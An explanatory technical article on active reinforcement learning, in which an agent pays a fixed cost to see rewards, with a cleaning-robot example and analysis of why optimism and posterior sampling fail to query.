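# Paying to learn rewards versus exploring unknown dynamics in reinforcement learning

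## The agent, its two unknowns and the price of seeing a reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. The agent takes an action, its surroundings change, and a number called the reward measures how good the outcome was. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. Nobody tells it which actions are right, and it usually has to learn both what its actions lead to and which outcomes earn reward.

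Most treatments of reinforcement learning let the agent learn the dynamics and the rewards together, because every step reveals the next state and a reward for free. This suits a video game with the score on the screen, but it fits poorly when a person has to inspect the work or a laboratory has to test a chemical. In those cases, the agent can observe the results of its actions for free, but someone has to pay to have them evaluated. Active reinforcement learning includes this cost in the agent's objective.

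### A robot and its owner

Take a cleaning robot in a small building. Every evening it leaves its dock, makes three moves and stops. The owner cares more about some rooms than others. With made-up numbers, the whole problem fits in a table:

| State | Action | Where it leads | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dock | Leave | Corridor, always | 0 |
| Corridor | Head for the kitchen | Kitchen, always | 0 |
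| Corridor | Head for the study | Study 8 times in 10; otherwise the door sticks and the robot stays in the corridor | 0 |
| Kitchen | Clean | End of the evening | 0.5 |
| Study | Clean | End of the evening | 1 |
| Corridor (last move) | Clean | End of the evening | 0 |

A *state* is the situation the agent is in, here the robot's location. The third column gives the *dynamics*, the probabilities of where each action leads from each state. The fourth gives the *reward function*, the rule that assigns a reward to each action in each state. A new robot knows only the first two columns. Each evening is an *episode*, a run that starts afresh, and its number of steps is the *horizon* $H$, here 3.

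Mathematicians call a problem of this form a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and not on how the agent got there. A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions: for each state and each step, it picks what to do. The *return* of an episode is the sum of its rewards. In the notation of Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, the *value* of a policy from state $s$ at step $h$ is the reward it can expect to collect from there to the end,

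$$V_h^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=h}^{H} r_t\big(s_t, \pi_t(s_t)\big) \,\Big|\, s_h = s\Big],$$

and the *Q-value* $Q_h^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the same quantity when the agent takes action $a$ now, whatever the policy would have chosen, and follows the policy afterwards. An optimal policy has the highest value possible, and there is always one that is best from every state at once.

From the dock, the policy "always do the kitchen" has value 0.5, and "always try the study" has value 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. These are also the Q-values of the two choices in the corridor, so the robot should head for the study. That conclusion depends on both unknowns. The kitchen would be better if the door opened less than half the time. It would also be better if the door behaved as in the table but the owner valued a clean study at less than 0.625.

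Suppose the robot tries the kitchen on its first evening, earns 0.5, and from then on repeats the best action it has seen. It never learns about the study, so it loses 0.3 an evening on average, or 30 over a hundred evenings. This total loss in return, compared with acting optimally from the start, is the agent's *regret*. To avoid such losses, an agent has to *explore*, meaning that it takes actions that do not look best so far in order to learn about them. One try is often not enough. A robot that goes to the study once has a one-in-five chance of finding the door stuck and earning nothing, and if it relied on that single result, it would return to the kitchen for good. It needs enough attempts for its observed success rate to settle near the true 8 in 10.

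### Paying to see the reward

So far the robot has seen its reward after every step. In a real building, somebody has to go and look at the floor. Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, define the active problem by adding one number to the ordinary one: a *query cost* $c > 0$, which is fixed and known to the agent. At each time step $t$ the agent chooses a pair $(i_t, a_t)$. The second entry is an ordinary action. The first is 1 if the agent wants to see the reward for that action (a *query*) and 0 if it does not. The agent's return after $T$ steps is

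$$\text{Return}(T) = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \big(\mathcal{R}(s_t, a_t) - i_t\, c\big),$$

where $\mathcal{R}(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward for what it did. The sum runs over every step, including those where the agent did not look. On an unqueried step the agent receives a blank, written ⊥, in place of a number, and it leaves its beliefs about the rewards as they were. It still sees which state it has landed in.

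Suppose each query subtracts $c = 0.1$ from the agent's total. A robot that cleans the study and queries ends with 0.9 and learns that a clean study is worth 1. If it doesn't query, it ends with 1 but learns nothing about the owner's taste. Any damage it does on the way, such as knocking over a vase, lowers its total whether or not it queries. The agent is therefore trying to maximise a total that it cannot calculate, because rewards it doesn't query still count but it never observes them.

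An unseen reward is different from a *sparse* one. In a sparse-reward problem, such as a maze that gives a reward of 1 at the exit and 0 everywhere else, the agent sees every reward, but most are zero. When it sees a zero, it learns that the square is worth nothing. If the reward were hidden, the square could still be worth 1 or −10 as far as the agent knows.

Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024), in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, tested what happens when an agent mixes the two up. Their agent moves on a 3×3 grid towards a goal worth 1, past penalty squares worth −10, and loses 0.2 each time it asks to see a reward. It learns by Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of every Q-value. When it recorded each blank as zero, it learned to walk over the penalty squares without asking, because unseen penalties counted as zero, and to ask only as it reached the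 goal. When it skipped the update after each blank, it never stopped asking to see its reward at every step. When it kept a table of the average reward seen so far for each action in each state, and filled in each blank from the table, it found the optimal policy in every version of the grid. This method is guaranteed to find the optimal policy only if every reward is visible at some point and the agent keeps returning to every state.

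Parisi and colleagues study a more general setting than active reinforcement learning. Their example is also a household robot, but its owner may be out or its sensors broken, so a request for feedback can fail, and the feedback may be wrong. In active reinforcement learning, a query always returns the true reward.

### Where the problem came from

The formulation goes back to *Active Reinforcement Learning*, a paper that David Krueger, Jan Leike, Owain Evans and John Salvatier presented at a workshop of the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2016 and posted online in 2020. People find it very hard to write down a reward function for tasks like driving in a busy city or holding a conversation. A person can instead watch the agent and score what it does. Nobody then needs to score situations that never come up, but the scoring still takes labour. The paper also mentions clinical trials,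 where the reward is a patient's outcome and measuring it takes expensive tests, and feedback from the users of a web application.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) had proposed a similar setting a few months earlier, in which the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of steps or episodes, while all of them count towards its performance. Its example is an office-cleaning robot whose real objective is how happy the user would be after spending hours inspecting the result, which nobody has time to do for every training run. In the variant the paper describes as most interesting, the agent chooses when to ask for the reward. Krueger and colleagues added an explicit price for seeing a reward, which made asking sparingly part of what the agent optimises.

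Schulze and Evans give the clearest case for including the price of seeing a reward in the problem. A medical trial compares two cheap treatments, and having doctors evaluate whether a treatment worked costs £5,000 for each additional patient. After 200 patients, the average difference between the treatments is tiny, and the researchers must decide whether to continue. The usual model for such a trial is a *bandit*, a reinforcement learning problem with a single state, where the agent only has to find the best of several actions (its "arms"). In the standard bandit, the decision depends on the estimated difference between the arms and the number of rounds remaining. The model leaves out the £5,000, so it cannot account for the fact that at some point another patient is not worth the money.

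Several recent papers also study settings where data is easy to collect but costly to label with rewards. In *Which Rewards Matter?*, Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues (2025) give the example of drug discovery, where software can list billions of candidate molecules but testing one takes weeks of laboratory assays and thousands of dollars. In *Bandits with costly reward observations*, Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues (2023) give the example of content moderation, where reliable labels come at substantial cost. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) studies language model training when the budget covers true answers for only some of the prompts. For the rest, the method builds labels from the model's own responses.

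A single price for every query is a simplification in many of these cases. *The Price of Knowledge* (Schur, Lago and Fiez, 2026) lets the cost depend on the action, since checking a short factual reply takes little effort, while checking a legal argument or a piece of code may take an expert. In a separate line of research, which includes *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization* (Bellinger, Coles and colleagues, 2020), the agent pays to observe the *state*. The robot would then pay to find out which room it is in.

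### Very cheap and very expensive queries

How hard the problem is depends on how $c$ compares with what the agent stands to gain. If $c$ is zero or nearly zero, the agent can query at every step and run any ordinary reinforcement learning method. If $c$ is very large, the agent should never query and instead act on its *prior*, its beliefs about the rewards before it had any evidence.

"Large" here means large compared with all the reward still to come, which can be far more than any single reward. Suppose the robot already knows the building and knows that a clean kitchen is worth 0.5. Its prior gives equal probability to the owner always valuing a clean study at 1 and always valuing it at 0.25. The average is 0.625, so with the sticking door a trip to the study is worth 0.5 an evening, the same as the kitchen. One query reveals the study's value. If it is 1, the robot does the study from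 then on and averages 0.8 an evening. If it is 0.25, the robot does the kitchen and gets 0.5. Before asking, the robot therefore expects 0.65 an evening with the answer and 0.5 without it. With a hundred evenings left after the query, the answer is worth 15, fifteen times the largest reward in the building. With two evenings left, it is worth 0.3. If a query costs $c = 1$, the robot should ask in the first case but not in the second.

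The experiments of Schulze and Evans show the same dependence on time remaining. They used a two-armed bandit whose arms pay 1 with probability 0.2 and 0.8, with a query cost of $c = 0.5$ and an agent that does not know which arm is which. If there are few enough rounds, the optimal agent never queries and picks an arm at random. With 12 rounds querying is already worthwhile, and with 30 the optimal agent is certain to query in the first few. Krueger and colleagues tested a much higher query cost of 10, running several algorithms on a chain of ten states with a reward only at the far end. Never querying did remarkably well, which they attributed to the difficulty of the task and a prior that was somewhat too optimistic about the rewards. An agent that never queries learns nothing about the rewards, so its performance depends on its prior beliefs about them.

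Between the extremes, the agent has to choose which steps are worth paying for. Many ordinary methods don't help with this choice because they explore through optimism in the face of uncertainty (acting as if every uncertain quantity had the best value the data still allow), which never gives the agent a reason to pay to see a reward.

### Two simplifying assumptions

Krueger and colleagues acknowledge making two assumptions for convenience, one of which is that the answer to a query comes immediately. Keeping a person on call for this is expensive, and immediate answers are impossible if the agent acts much faster than a person can judge. They suggest that a query cost that varies with the situation could deal with the expense, and they leave delayed answers to later work.

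The other assumption is that the agent can ask only about what it is doing now. The robot may ask about the study while cleaning it, but not about the study as it was on an earlier day or about a room it has never entered. Krueger and colleagues defend this for cases where the person sees something missing from the agent's state, such as a stain that the robot's sensors miss, because the person then has to judge the real scene. They note that if the state captures everything relevant, the agent could just as well ask about past or hypothetical situations.

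Under this restriction, asking about the study means paying $c$ and spending however many evenings it takes to get through the door. Without the restriction, the robot could first learn its way around the whole building without seeing any rewards, and then put its questions to the owner. Chaudhari and colleagues avoid the restriction by working from a stored dataset, in which they can buy a reward for any recorded state. They do this to separate the choice of what to ask about from the problem of reaching it. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva, 2026) also starts from a stored dataset, and its analysis shows the limit of doing so. The bound it proves on the learned policy's shortfall has one part that better-chosen reward labels can shrink and another that labels cannot reduce, because it depends only on the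 stored transitions.

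## What a free step teaches and what a paid query teaches

When the cleaning robot heads for the study, it sees where it ends up, so it learns whether the door opened. It learns how much the owner values a clean study only if it pays the query cost. After ten trips without a query, it can roughly estimate how often the door sticks, but it has learned nothing more about the owner's preferences.

The agent learns about the dynamics from every step, but it learns about the rewards only from steps it queries. A step without a query has no fee, but it still takes time. A trip to the study uses up an evening that the robot could have spent in the kitchen. If a clean study turns out to be worth 0.25, each trip earns 0.2 on average instead of the kitchen's 0.5. A query adds a fee of $c$ to that loss.

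### Three differences from ordinary reinforcement learning

In both ordinary and active reinforcement learning, an ideal agent takes an action that looks worse if it expects the information gained to be worth more than the loss. In active reinforcement learning, it also pays for a query when the expected value of the answer exceeds the query's cost, $c$. Krueger and colleagues list three ways this changes the agent's behaviour.

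In a bandit, the agent has no dynamics to learn, so it should try an arm it believes to be worse only if it is going to query the reward. Otherwise it gives up reward and learns nothing. The best strategy is to query for some number of rounds and then stop for good. A round without a query leaves the agent with the same information and one round fewer to use it, so the next query can only be worth less.

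This reasoning fails when there are several states. A robot that goes to the study without asking still learns about the door, and what it learns can make a later question more valuable.

Another difference is that an agent that knows the dynamics can leave some rewards unqueried forever. Every game of chess passes through the opening position exactly once, so a reward for being there would add the same amount to every game. Krueger and colleagues call actions with this property *unavoidable*. The robot has to leave the dock every evening, so it has no reason to query the reward for leaving.

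Finally, the agent can learn the dynamics without paying any query cost. In some problems, the best agent therefore learns about the dynamics before it asks about any reward, so that it can choose its questions better. Suppose the robot knows that no reward exceeds 1 and that a clean kitchen is worth 0.5. If the study door opens less than half the time, the study can't beat the kitchen, so the robot doesn't need to ask what a clean study is worth. If the door opens 80% of the time, the answer could change what the robot does every evening.

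Whether the robot should wait to query depends on the query cost $c$ and the reward it gives up by waiting. If the kitchen is worth 0.5 an evening, the robot can lose up to 1 in reward by testing the door for two evenings. That could be worthwhile if it avoids several pointless queries at $c = 1$. At $c = 0.1$, the robot would probably do better to ask as soon as it gets through the door, since waiting means making the trip again.

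### Loss from wrong dynamics and loss from wrong rewards

An agent that plans from estimates can go wrong in two ways, and a standard result, the *simulation lemma*, separates them. Let $\epsilon_R$ be the largest error in the agent's estimate of any reward. Let $\epsilon_T$ be the largest error in its next-state probabilities, adding up the absolute differences over all the states it might land in. If the robot believes that the door opens 7 times in 10 when the truth is 8, it is off by 0.1 for the study and by 0.1 for the corridor, so $\epsilon_T = 0.2$. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a horizon of $H$ steps, Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, derive the usual bound on the gap between a policy's true value $V^\pi$ and its estimated value $\hat V^\pi$:

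$$|V^{\pi} - \hat{V}^{\pi}| \;\le\; H\,\epsilon_R + \frac{H(H-1)}{4}\,\epsilon_T.$$

The first term arises because the agent can misjudge the reward by up to $\epsilon_R$ at each of $H$ steps. The second term grows faster with $H$ because a mistake about where an action leads also affects everything the agent expects to collect afterwards. With $k$ steps left, a mistake of $\epsilon_T$ can distort the value by up to $k\epsilon_T/2$, and summing this over the episode gives $H(H-1)\epsilon_T/4$. For the robot, with $H = 3$, the bound is $3\epsilon_R + 1.5\epsilon_T$. With $H = 100$, it is $100\epsilon_R + 2475\epsilon_T$.

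The lemma bounds how much one policy's value can differ between two models. The agent picks the policy with the highest estimated value. Its estimate for that policy may be too high and its estimate for the best policy too low, each by at most the bound, so the true value of the policy it picks is at most twice the bound below that of the best policy.

The bound is often loose. For the robot's mistake about the door, it allows an error of 0.3 in the study's value, but the actual error is 0.1. Lobel and Parr found that this looseness is systematic because, in the usual proof, the model can misplace more probability at every step, even after the total exceeds 1. With $H = 100$, $\epsilon_T = 0.1$ and perfect knowledge of the rewards, the bound is 247.5, although no policy can earn more than 100. Their improved bound is about 80. So errors in the dynamics do compound, but quadratic growth describes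 their effect well only while they are small.

Every step reduces the transition error $\epsilon_T$ for the action taken, with or without a query, but only queries reduce the reward error $\epsilon_R$. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) has a version of the lemma that splits the gap step by step into transition errors and reward errors. If the agent already knows the rewards, the reward errors are zero and it only has to learn the dynamics.

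*On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly each error falls in a synthetic control problem, where small random neural networks defined the dynamics and rewards and other networks learned to copy them. The average squared error of the learned dynamics shrank in proportion to $N^{-0.11}$, where $N$ is the number of samples, and that of the learned rewards in proportion to $N^{-0.96}$. Ten times as much data cut the reward error by a factor of nine but the dynamics error by only about a fifth. The gap is plausible because a reward is a single number and a next state is a list of numbers, but its size depends on the dimensions and networks used.

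Timor and colleagues also derived a formula for splitting a budget between reward samples and dynamics samples. The best split shifts towards dynamics samples when reward labels cost more, and towards reward samples when the planning horizon is shorter. I trust the directions of these shifts more than the amounts, because with worst-case constants the formula overshot the best ratio on one benchmark by a factor of about 2,000. The theory also assumes deterministic dynamics, so it doesn't cover a door that sticks at random.

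### Which rewards can change a choice

The simulation lemma treats every state alike, but an agent doesn't need to know every reward equally well. A policy's value can also be written as

$$V^{\pi} = \sum_{s,a} d^{\pi}(s,a)\, r(s,a),$$

where $d^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the number of times per episode that the policy can expect to take action $a$ in state $s$. These visit counts depend on the dynamics and the policy, and the rewards play no part in them. If the owner changes their mind about the study, the robot's knowledge of the door is as useful as before. That is why theorists can pair one set of transition probabilities with a whole class of reward functions, as *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (2026) does. For a single task, some transitions are irrelevant too, such as those in a wing of the building that no good policy enters. Only someone who might be given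 any task at all needs the whole map.

A policy's value counts an action's reward once for each time the policy takes that action. If the true reward is 1 higher than the agent thinks, each policy's true value is higher by the number of times it takes the action. If that number is the same for every policy, as with an unavoidable action, all the values rise equally and the best policy stays the best. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses a weaker condition that applies more often. If all the policies that could still turn out to be optimal visit a state about equally often, learning that state's reward doesn't help to choose between them, even if some bad policy would avoid the state.

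Some combinations of rewards don't matter either. Suppose the owner pays an extra 0.3 for entering the kitchen and takes 0.3 off for cleaning it. Since the robot always cleans the kitchen once it is there, no policy's return changes. This is an example of *potential shaping*, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$. Here $\Phi$ is any function of the state and $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards, which is 1 for the robot. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains why such a change leaves the optimal policies alone whatever the dynamics: along a path the added terms cancel, except at the two ends. (The end of the path has to contribute nothing, as it does when the discounting goes on for ever.)

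Schulze and Evans use two small environments, Late Fork and Early Fork, to illustrate what this means for queries. Both are deterministic, and the agent knows where each action leads but not what reward it gives. In Late Fork, the agent has only one action in each state until the last, where it chooses between two.

Suppose a Late Fork has 4 unavoidable actions before the final choice between two actions, each query costs $c = 0.5$, and rewards are noisy enough to call for three queries per action. Querying all six actions takes 18 queries and costs 9, while querying only the two at the fork takes 6 queries and costs 3. The agent can earn at most 1 per episode, or 30 over 30 episodes, so querying every action wastes a fifth of the maximum return on answers that can't affect the agent's choice. With 18 unavoidable actions instead of 4, querying every action would cost 30, the entire maximum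 return.

In Early Fork, the agent chooses between two paths at the start and has no choices after that. Every reward matters because the value of each path is the sum of its rewards. If each path is five actions long, three queries per action cost 15 in total. The agent needs only the two sums, but it has to query the rewards one action at a time.

The agent can sometimes stop querying rewards early. For example, if each reward is a fixed number between 0 and 1, the rewards on the left path add up to 4, and the first two of the five rewards on the right path are 0, then the right path can total at most 3. The agent doesn't need to query the last three rewards on the right.

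An agent that didn't know the dynamics could not tell at first which of the two environments it was in. It could find out by running one episode to each end without querying. It would lose at most 2 in reward by doing this, and in the Late Fork above it would then save 6 in queries.

Real problems rarely divide so neatly into rewards that matter and rewards that don't. Zhang and colleagues give a graded version. In their bound for learning from a stored dataset, the part that labels can reduce is proportional to

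$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^{*}}\big[\sigma(s,a)^2\big]},$$

where $\sigma(s,a)$ is the uncertainty about a reward and $d^{*}$ is the distribution of states and actions that the truly optimal policy visits. A room that the best policy never enters can stay a mystery. This relies on their method deliberately underestimating uncertain rewards, so that an unlabelled room never looks better than it is. The difficulty is that nobody knows where the optimal policy goes until they know the rewards. Zhang and colleagues use the best policy found so far as a stand-in, and they label rewards that are uncertain and lie on the way to states that currently look valuable.

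Chaudhari and colleagues studied the same question by examining which reward labels were best to query. Three kinds of state appeared repeatedly: states on the best path, states near it from which the agent could recover after a chance deviation, and states with penalties. The penalty states appeared partly because the agent treated unlabelled rewards as zero, so without labels there, it would not have learned to avoid those states.

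Their tests also show that a simple rule for choosing which states to label can do very badly. In CliffWalk, a standard test in which the agent has to get past a cliff without falling off, they labelled 30% of the states. Labelling states that the current policy tended to visit gave an average return of −93, and labelling random states gave −1,275. Random choice did better in a test with two rooms joined by a narrow passage. With half the states labelled, it earned 0.7 out of a possible 1, compared with 0.2 for choosing states by the current policy, which rarely reached the passage.

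### Experiments on which rewards to buy

Krueger and colleagues tried to turn the idea of unavoidable actions into an algorithm. They ran each agent for 4,096 episodes in three small environments, with query costs of 1 and 10. The first environment was the ten-state chain mentioned earlier. The second, "long-Y", was also of length 10 and had a long stem that every policy must follow before a fork, so only the two end states are worth querying. The third was a 4×4 grid with rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 along the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. Each agent started with a standard normal prior for each reward.

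The agents all chose their ordinary actions in the same way. At the start of an episode they drew one reward function at random from their current beliefs and followed the best policy for it. They differed in how they decided when to query:

- Two baselines used a fixed allowance, either 25 queries for each action in each state or the same total spread freely. Krueger and colleagues tuned the 25 by hand, which they note wouldn't usually be possible in a real application.
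- The simulation rules tried out several allowances in imagined environments drawn from the agent's beliefs and used whichever did best. A cheaper variant assumed that the agent could get an answer without having to travel to the state. It could be rerun every episode, to suit the time remaining.
- The value-of-information rules gave each reward its own allowance.

The last group works by comparing two imaginary agents that differ only in whether they know the reward $R(s,a)$. The value of information, VOI, is how much more the informed agent expects to earn per episode. With $E$ episodes left, the rule allows

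$$N(s,a) = \frac{k \cdot E \cdot \text{VOI}[R(s,a)]}{c}$$

queries, where $k$ sets how eager the agent is to ask. On the stem of the long-Y, both imaginary agents do the same thing, so the VOI is zero and the rule never queries.

As expected, the value-of-information rules did better on the long-Y, because they didn't query the unavoidable states. On the chain, they earned more reward than the simulation rules but spent so much more on queries that they did worse overall. Krueger and colleagues report similar results on the grid.

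The formula may explain why the rules overspent. Multiplying both sides by $c$ shows that the full allowance for one reward costs $k \cdot E \cdot \text{VOI}$. The experiments used $k = 1$, so an agent that used its whole allowance would spend everything it expected to gain from knowing that reward. Its estimate of that gain should fall as answers come in, which stops it sooner, but the rule has no built-in margin. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a smaller $k$ might have helped.

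The value-of-information rules also timed their queries poorly, making relatively few in the early episodes, when an answer would have been useful for longest. Krueger and colleagues blame their estimation method, which used one imagined environment at a time, because even a valuable reward makes no difference in many of those environments. The method also treated each query as revealing the exact reward, although it returned a noisy sample, and did not account for the difficulty of reaching some states.

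They say the results shouldn't be taken as a rigorous evaluation of the algorithms. A more basic limit is that they describe the work as covering environments with known dynamics. The experiments therefore support skipping unavoidable actions, but don't test whether learning the dynamics first is worthwhile.

### Paying to see the state

An agent may instead have to pay to observe its state, as in the problem that Bellinger and colleagues study. The reward is free at every step, and when the agent doesn't pay, it guesses its state from its own model of the dynamics. Their example is a doctor deciding which tests to order for a skin blemish. Looking at the blemish is cheap, but laboratory work is slow and expensive.

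Their agent uses Q-learning, but at each step it also chooses whether to measure or estimate. As its model improves, estimating becomes the better choice because it avoids the fee. On a deterministic chain, the agent replaced all its measurements with estimates in fewer than 30 episodes. On an 8×8 frozen lake, also deterministic, it averaged 18.5 steps and 10.5 measurements per episode, while ordinary Q-learning needed only 14 steps but had to measure after each one. On a slippery version of the lake, where a move can take the agent in an unintended direction, it began relying on its estimates only after about 1,000 episodes.

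Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* that an agent that pays for rewards will eventually stop, because its estimate of each expected reward improves until another answer is not worth the fee. But if the dynamics are random, an agent that pays to see the state may never be able to stop, even if it knows the dynamics perfectly. For example, the robot can know that the study door opens exactly 8 times in 10 and still not know whether it opened this evening.

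A query can also lead to worse future states instead of reducing the reward immediately. Gao and colleagues consider a health app that surveys users to find out how they are doing. Each survey helps the app choose its next message, but too many surveys wear people out and make later messages less effective.

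## Why optimism never pays to see a reward

An agent that learns about rewards only from queries needs a rule for when to query. Most standard exploration methods can't provide one. The clearest case is optimism, where the agent acts as if its environment were the best one consistent with its data.

### How optimism normally corrects itself

Suppose a bandit has two arms, and the agent knows that arm A gives a reward of 0.5. It has never pulled arm B, whose reward could be anything up to 1 but averages 0.2. An optimistic agent assumes that B gives 1, so it pulls B. In an ordinary bandit, it sees the reward, lowers its estimate of B, and goes back to A once B no longer looks better.

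Many optimistic methods do this with an exploration bonus, an extra artificial reward for whatever the agent knows poorly. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, start from a method called MBIE-EB, which replaces the reward for action $a$ in state $s$ with

$$\tilde R(s,a) = \bar R(s,a) + \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N(s,a)}}.$$

Here $\bar R(s,a)$ is the average reward the agent has seen for that action, $N(s,a)$ is the number of times it has taken the action, and $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus. The agent follows the best policy for these raised rewards. With $\beta = 1$ and an observed average near 0.2, B's raised reward is 0.7 after four pulls and 0.49 after twelve. The agent then returns to A, having lost 12 × 0.3 = 3.6 in reward.

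Optimism is a good rule in this setting because either result is acceptable. If B had been as good as the agent hoped, the agent would have earned a lot. B was bad, but the agent saw the low rewards and stopped choosing it. This second case requires the agent to see the rewards.

### Why a query always looks like a waste

Now suppose that the agent sees a reward only if it pays $c$. Take any environment whose dynamics and rewards the agent knows completely, and let $V(s')$ be the most it can expect to earn from the next state $s'$ onwards. The best it can do after taking action $a$ in state $s$, with and without a query, is

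$$Q(s, a, \text{query}) = r(s,a) - c + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s'),$$

$$Q(s, a, \text{no query}) = r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s').$$

Querying changes neither the reward nor the next state, so it lowers an action's value by exactly the query cost $c$. This holds for every action in every state, however small $c$ is and however many steps remain. The best policy in a known environment therefore never queries.

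That is a problem for optimistic agents, which plan as if they knew their environment when they don't. At each round, an optimistic agent builds the most favourable model its data allow, works out the best policy for that model and follows it. Schulze and Evans point out that this amounts to temporarily treating the optimistic model as known. In that model, B gives a reward of 1 and there is nothing left to find out, so the agent pulls B without a query. It receives a blank, so its reward estimates don't change. It then builds the same model of the rewards and makes the same decision every round until time runs out.

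The proof relies on the queried and unqueried versions of an action leading to the same next state. The robot does end up in the same room either way, but it knows more if it queried. Schulze and Evans turn active reinforcement learning into an ordinary planning problem by adding the agent's beliefs to the state. In that larger problem, the two versions lead to different states, and the knowledge gained from the query can be worth more than $c$. Optimistic planning leaves the agent's beliefs out of the state, so it subtracts $c$ for a query without counting the value of the answer.

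The proof also assumes that the agent knows what a query does. An agent that didn't know this might try a few queries because they were unfamiliar, but it would stop once it learned that each one costs $c$ and does not lead to a new state.

### What this costs in the two-arm example

Let $c = 0.1$ and give the agent 100 steps. It has four choices at each step:

| Choice | Value in the optimistic model | True value | What the agent sees |
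| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, no query | 0.5 | 0.5 | A blank |
| A, query | 0.4 | 0.4 | A reward it already knows |
| B, no query | 1 | 0.2 | A blank |
| B, query | 0.9 | 0.1 | B's reward |

The optimistic agent takes B every time and never queries. It earns 20, while an agent that always took A would earn 50, so it loses 30. An agent that pulled B ten times with a query each time and then switched to A would lose 0.3 in reward and 0.1 in query cost on each of the ten pulls, or 4 in total. This plan would beat optimism at any query cost below 2.7.

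The gap widens with time. Over 10,000 steps the optimistic agent loses 3,000, and ten queried pulls followed by a switch still lose 4. (With noisy rewards, a longer run would justify more than ten queries, since a handful of lucky answers could keep the agent on B.)

The optimistic agent does badly only because it overestimates B's reward. If B really gave 0.9, the best possible strategy would be to pull it every time without paying to see the reward. The agent does this whether or not its estimate is correct.

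Krueger and colleagues make the same point about bandits in general. With $K$ arms, the agent has $2K$ actions, since it can pull each arm with or without a query, and each queried pull is worse by $c$ than the same pull without a query. They conclude that strategies like optimism "cannot tell us when to query".

### Posterior sampling

*Posterior sampling*, also called Thompson sampling, is the main alternative to optimism, and Krueger and colleagues used it in their experiments. At the start of each episode, the agent draws one environment at random from its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that environment. The agent explores because it sometimes draws an environment in which an untested action is best.

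The drawn environment specifies every reward, so the best policy for it never queries. Suppose the agent gives equal probability to B paying 0.2 and B paying 1. It pulls B on about half the steps and A on the rest, and since it never sees B's reward, the probabilities stay at one half. If B pays 0.2, the agent loses 15 over 100 steps on average. If B pays 1, it loses 25, because it keeps pulling A.

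Lattimore and Szepesvári (2019), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring*, give the example of a spam filter. For each email, the filter can guess "spam" or "not spam", losing 1 if it is wrong, or pay a small cost $c$ to learn the true label. Its prior gives equal probability to all emails being spam and to none being spam, so paying once would reveal every label. But for any $c > 0$, posterior sampling never pays, because in both cases the best action is the correct guess, which has no loss. It guesses at random forever and loses about 500 over 1,000 emails, whereas paying once would limit the total loss to $c$.

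Their correction for the harder class of such problems, which according to Krueger and colleagues includes active bandits, is to pick an action uniformly at random with a small probability and use posterior sampling otherwise. The random picks provide information that posterior sampling alone would never gather.

### Q-learning with random exploration

Q-learning often explores more crudely, taking the action with the highest estimated Q-value on most steps and a random action on a small fraction of them. This rule doesn't depend on a model of the environment, so the argument about planning doesn't apply directly. But the true Q-value of querying an action is always $c$ lower than the Q-value of the same action without a query. As Schulze and Evans observe, a learner whose estimates approach the true values therefore learns not to query any action.

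An agent that sometimes acts at random will make some queries by accident. If the agent in the two-arm example acts at random on one step in ten, choosing evenly among the four options in the table, it queries B about 2.5 times in 100 steps. These queries are spread across actions by chance, and they become rare if the agent explores less over time, as it normally would. Random exploration fails when an action needs many queries before the agent can judge it.

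An earlier experiment on the 3×3 grid is consistent with this, even though its Q-learner always queried its reward. The Q-learner skipped its update whenever it saw no reward, so its estimates for unqueried actions stayed wrong and it never learned that those actions were cheaper.

Even a planner that takes the agent's beliefs into account can end up querying too little. Schulze and Evans tried one that simulates possible futures, including the answers to its own queries, and uses a simple Q-learner to estimate what happens beyond a certain point. The Q-learner was trained on real rewards, so it could improve only if the agent queried. The agent queried only if an answer led to higher rewards later in its simulations, which required the Q-learner to make use of the answer. But even after a simulated arm had given a high reward ten times out of ten, the Q-learner was as likely to pick the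 other arm as before. Schulze and Evans call this a vicious circle, and in their experiments the planner queried far too rarely.

### Two ways for a bonus to go wrong

An optimistic agent needs a count $N$ to compute its bonus. When some rewards are hidden, the programmer must choose whether $N$ counts the rewards the agent has seen or the visits it has made, but neither count works on its own.

If $N$ counts rewards seen, it doesn't grow when the agent doesn't query, so the bonus never shrinks. This is why the agent pulls B forever. Kazemipour and colleagues describe the same problem in environments where the agent can never see some rewards. Their basic method gives separate bonuses to uncertain rewards and uncertain dynamics, and the bonus for a reward depends only on the number of visits on which the reward was visible. If a reward is never visible, that number never grows, and the agent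 keeps returning to try to learn it.

If $N$ counts visits, the bonus shrinks with each visit even though the agent learns nothing about the reward. Its choices then depend on the programmer's starting guess. In the two-arm example with $\beta = 1$, if the starting guess for B is 0, B's raised reward falls to 0.45 after five unseen pulls and the agent stops choosing B. That is the right choice if B's true reward is 0.2, but if it is 0.9, the agent loses 0.4 on each of the 95 remaining steps, or 38 in all. If the starting guess is 0.6, the agent chooses B forever, because 0.6 is higher than the other arm's 0.5 even without a bonus.

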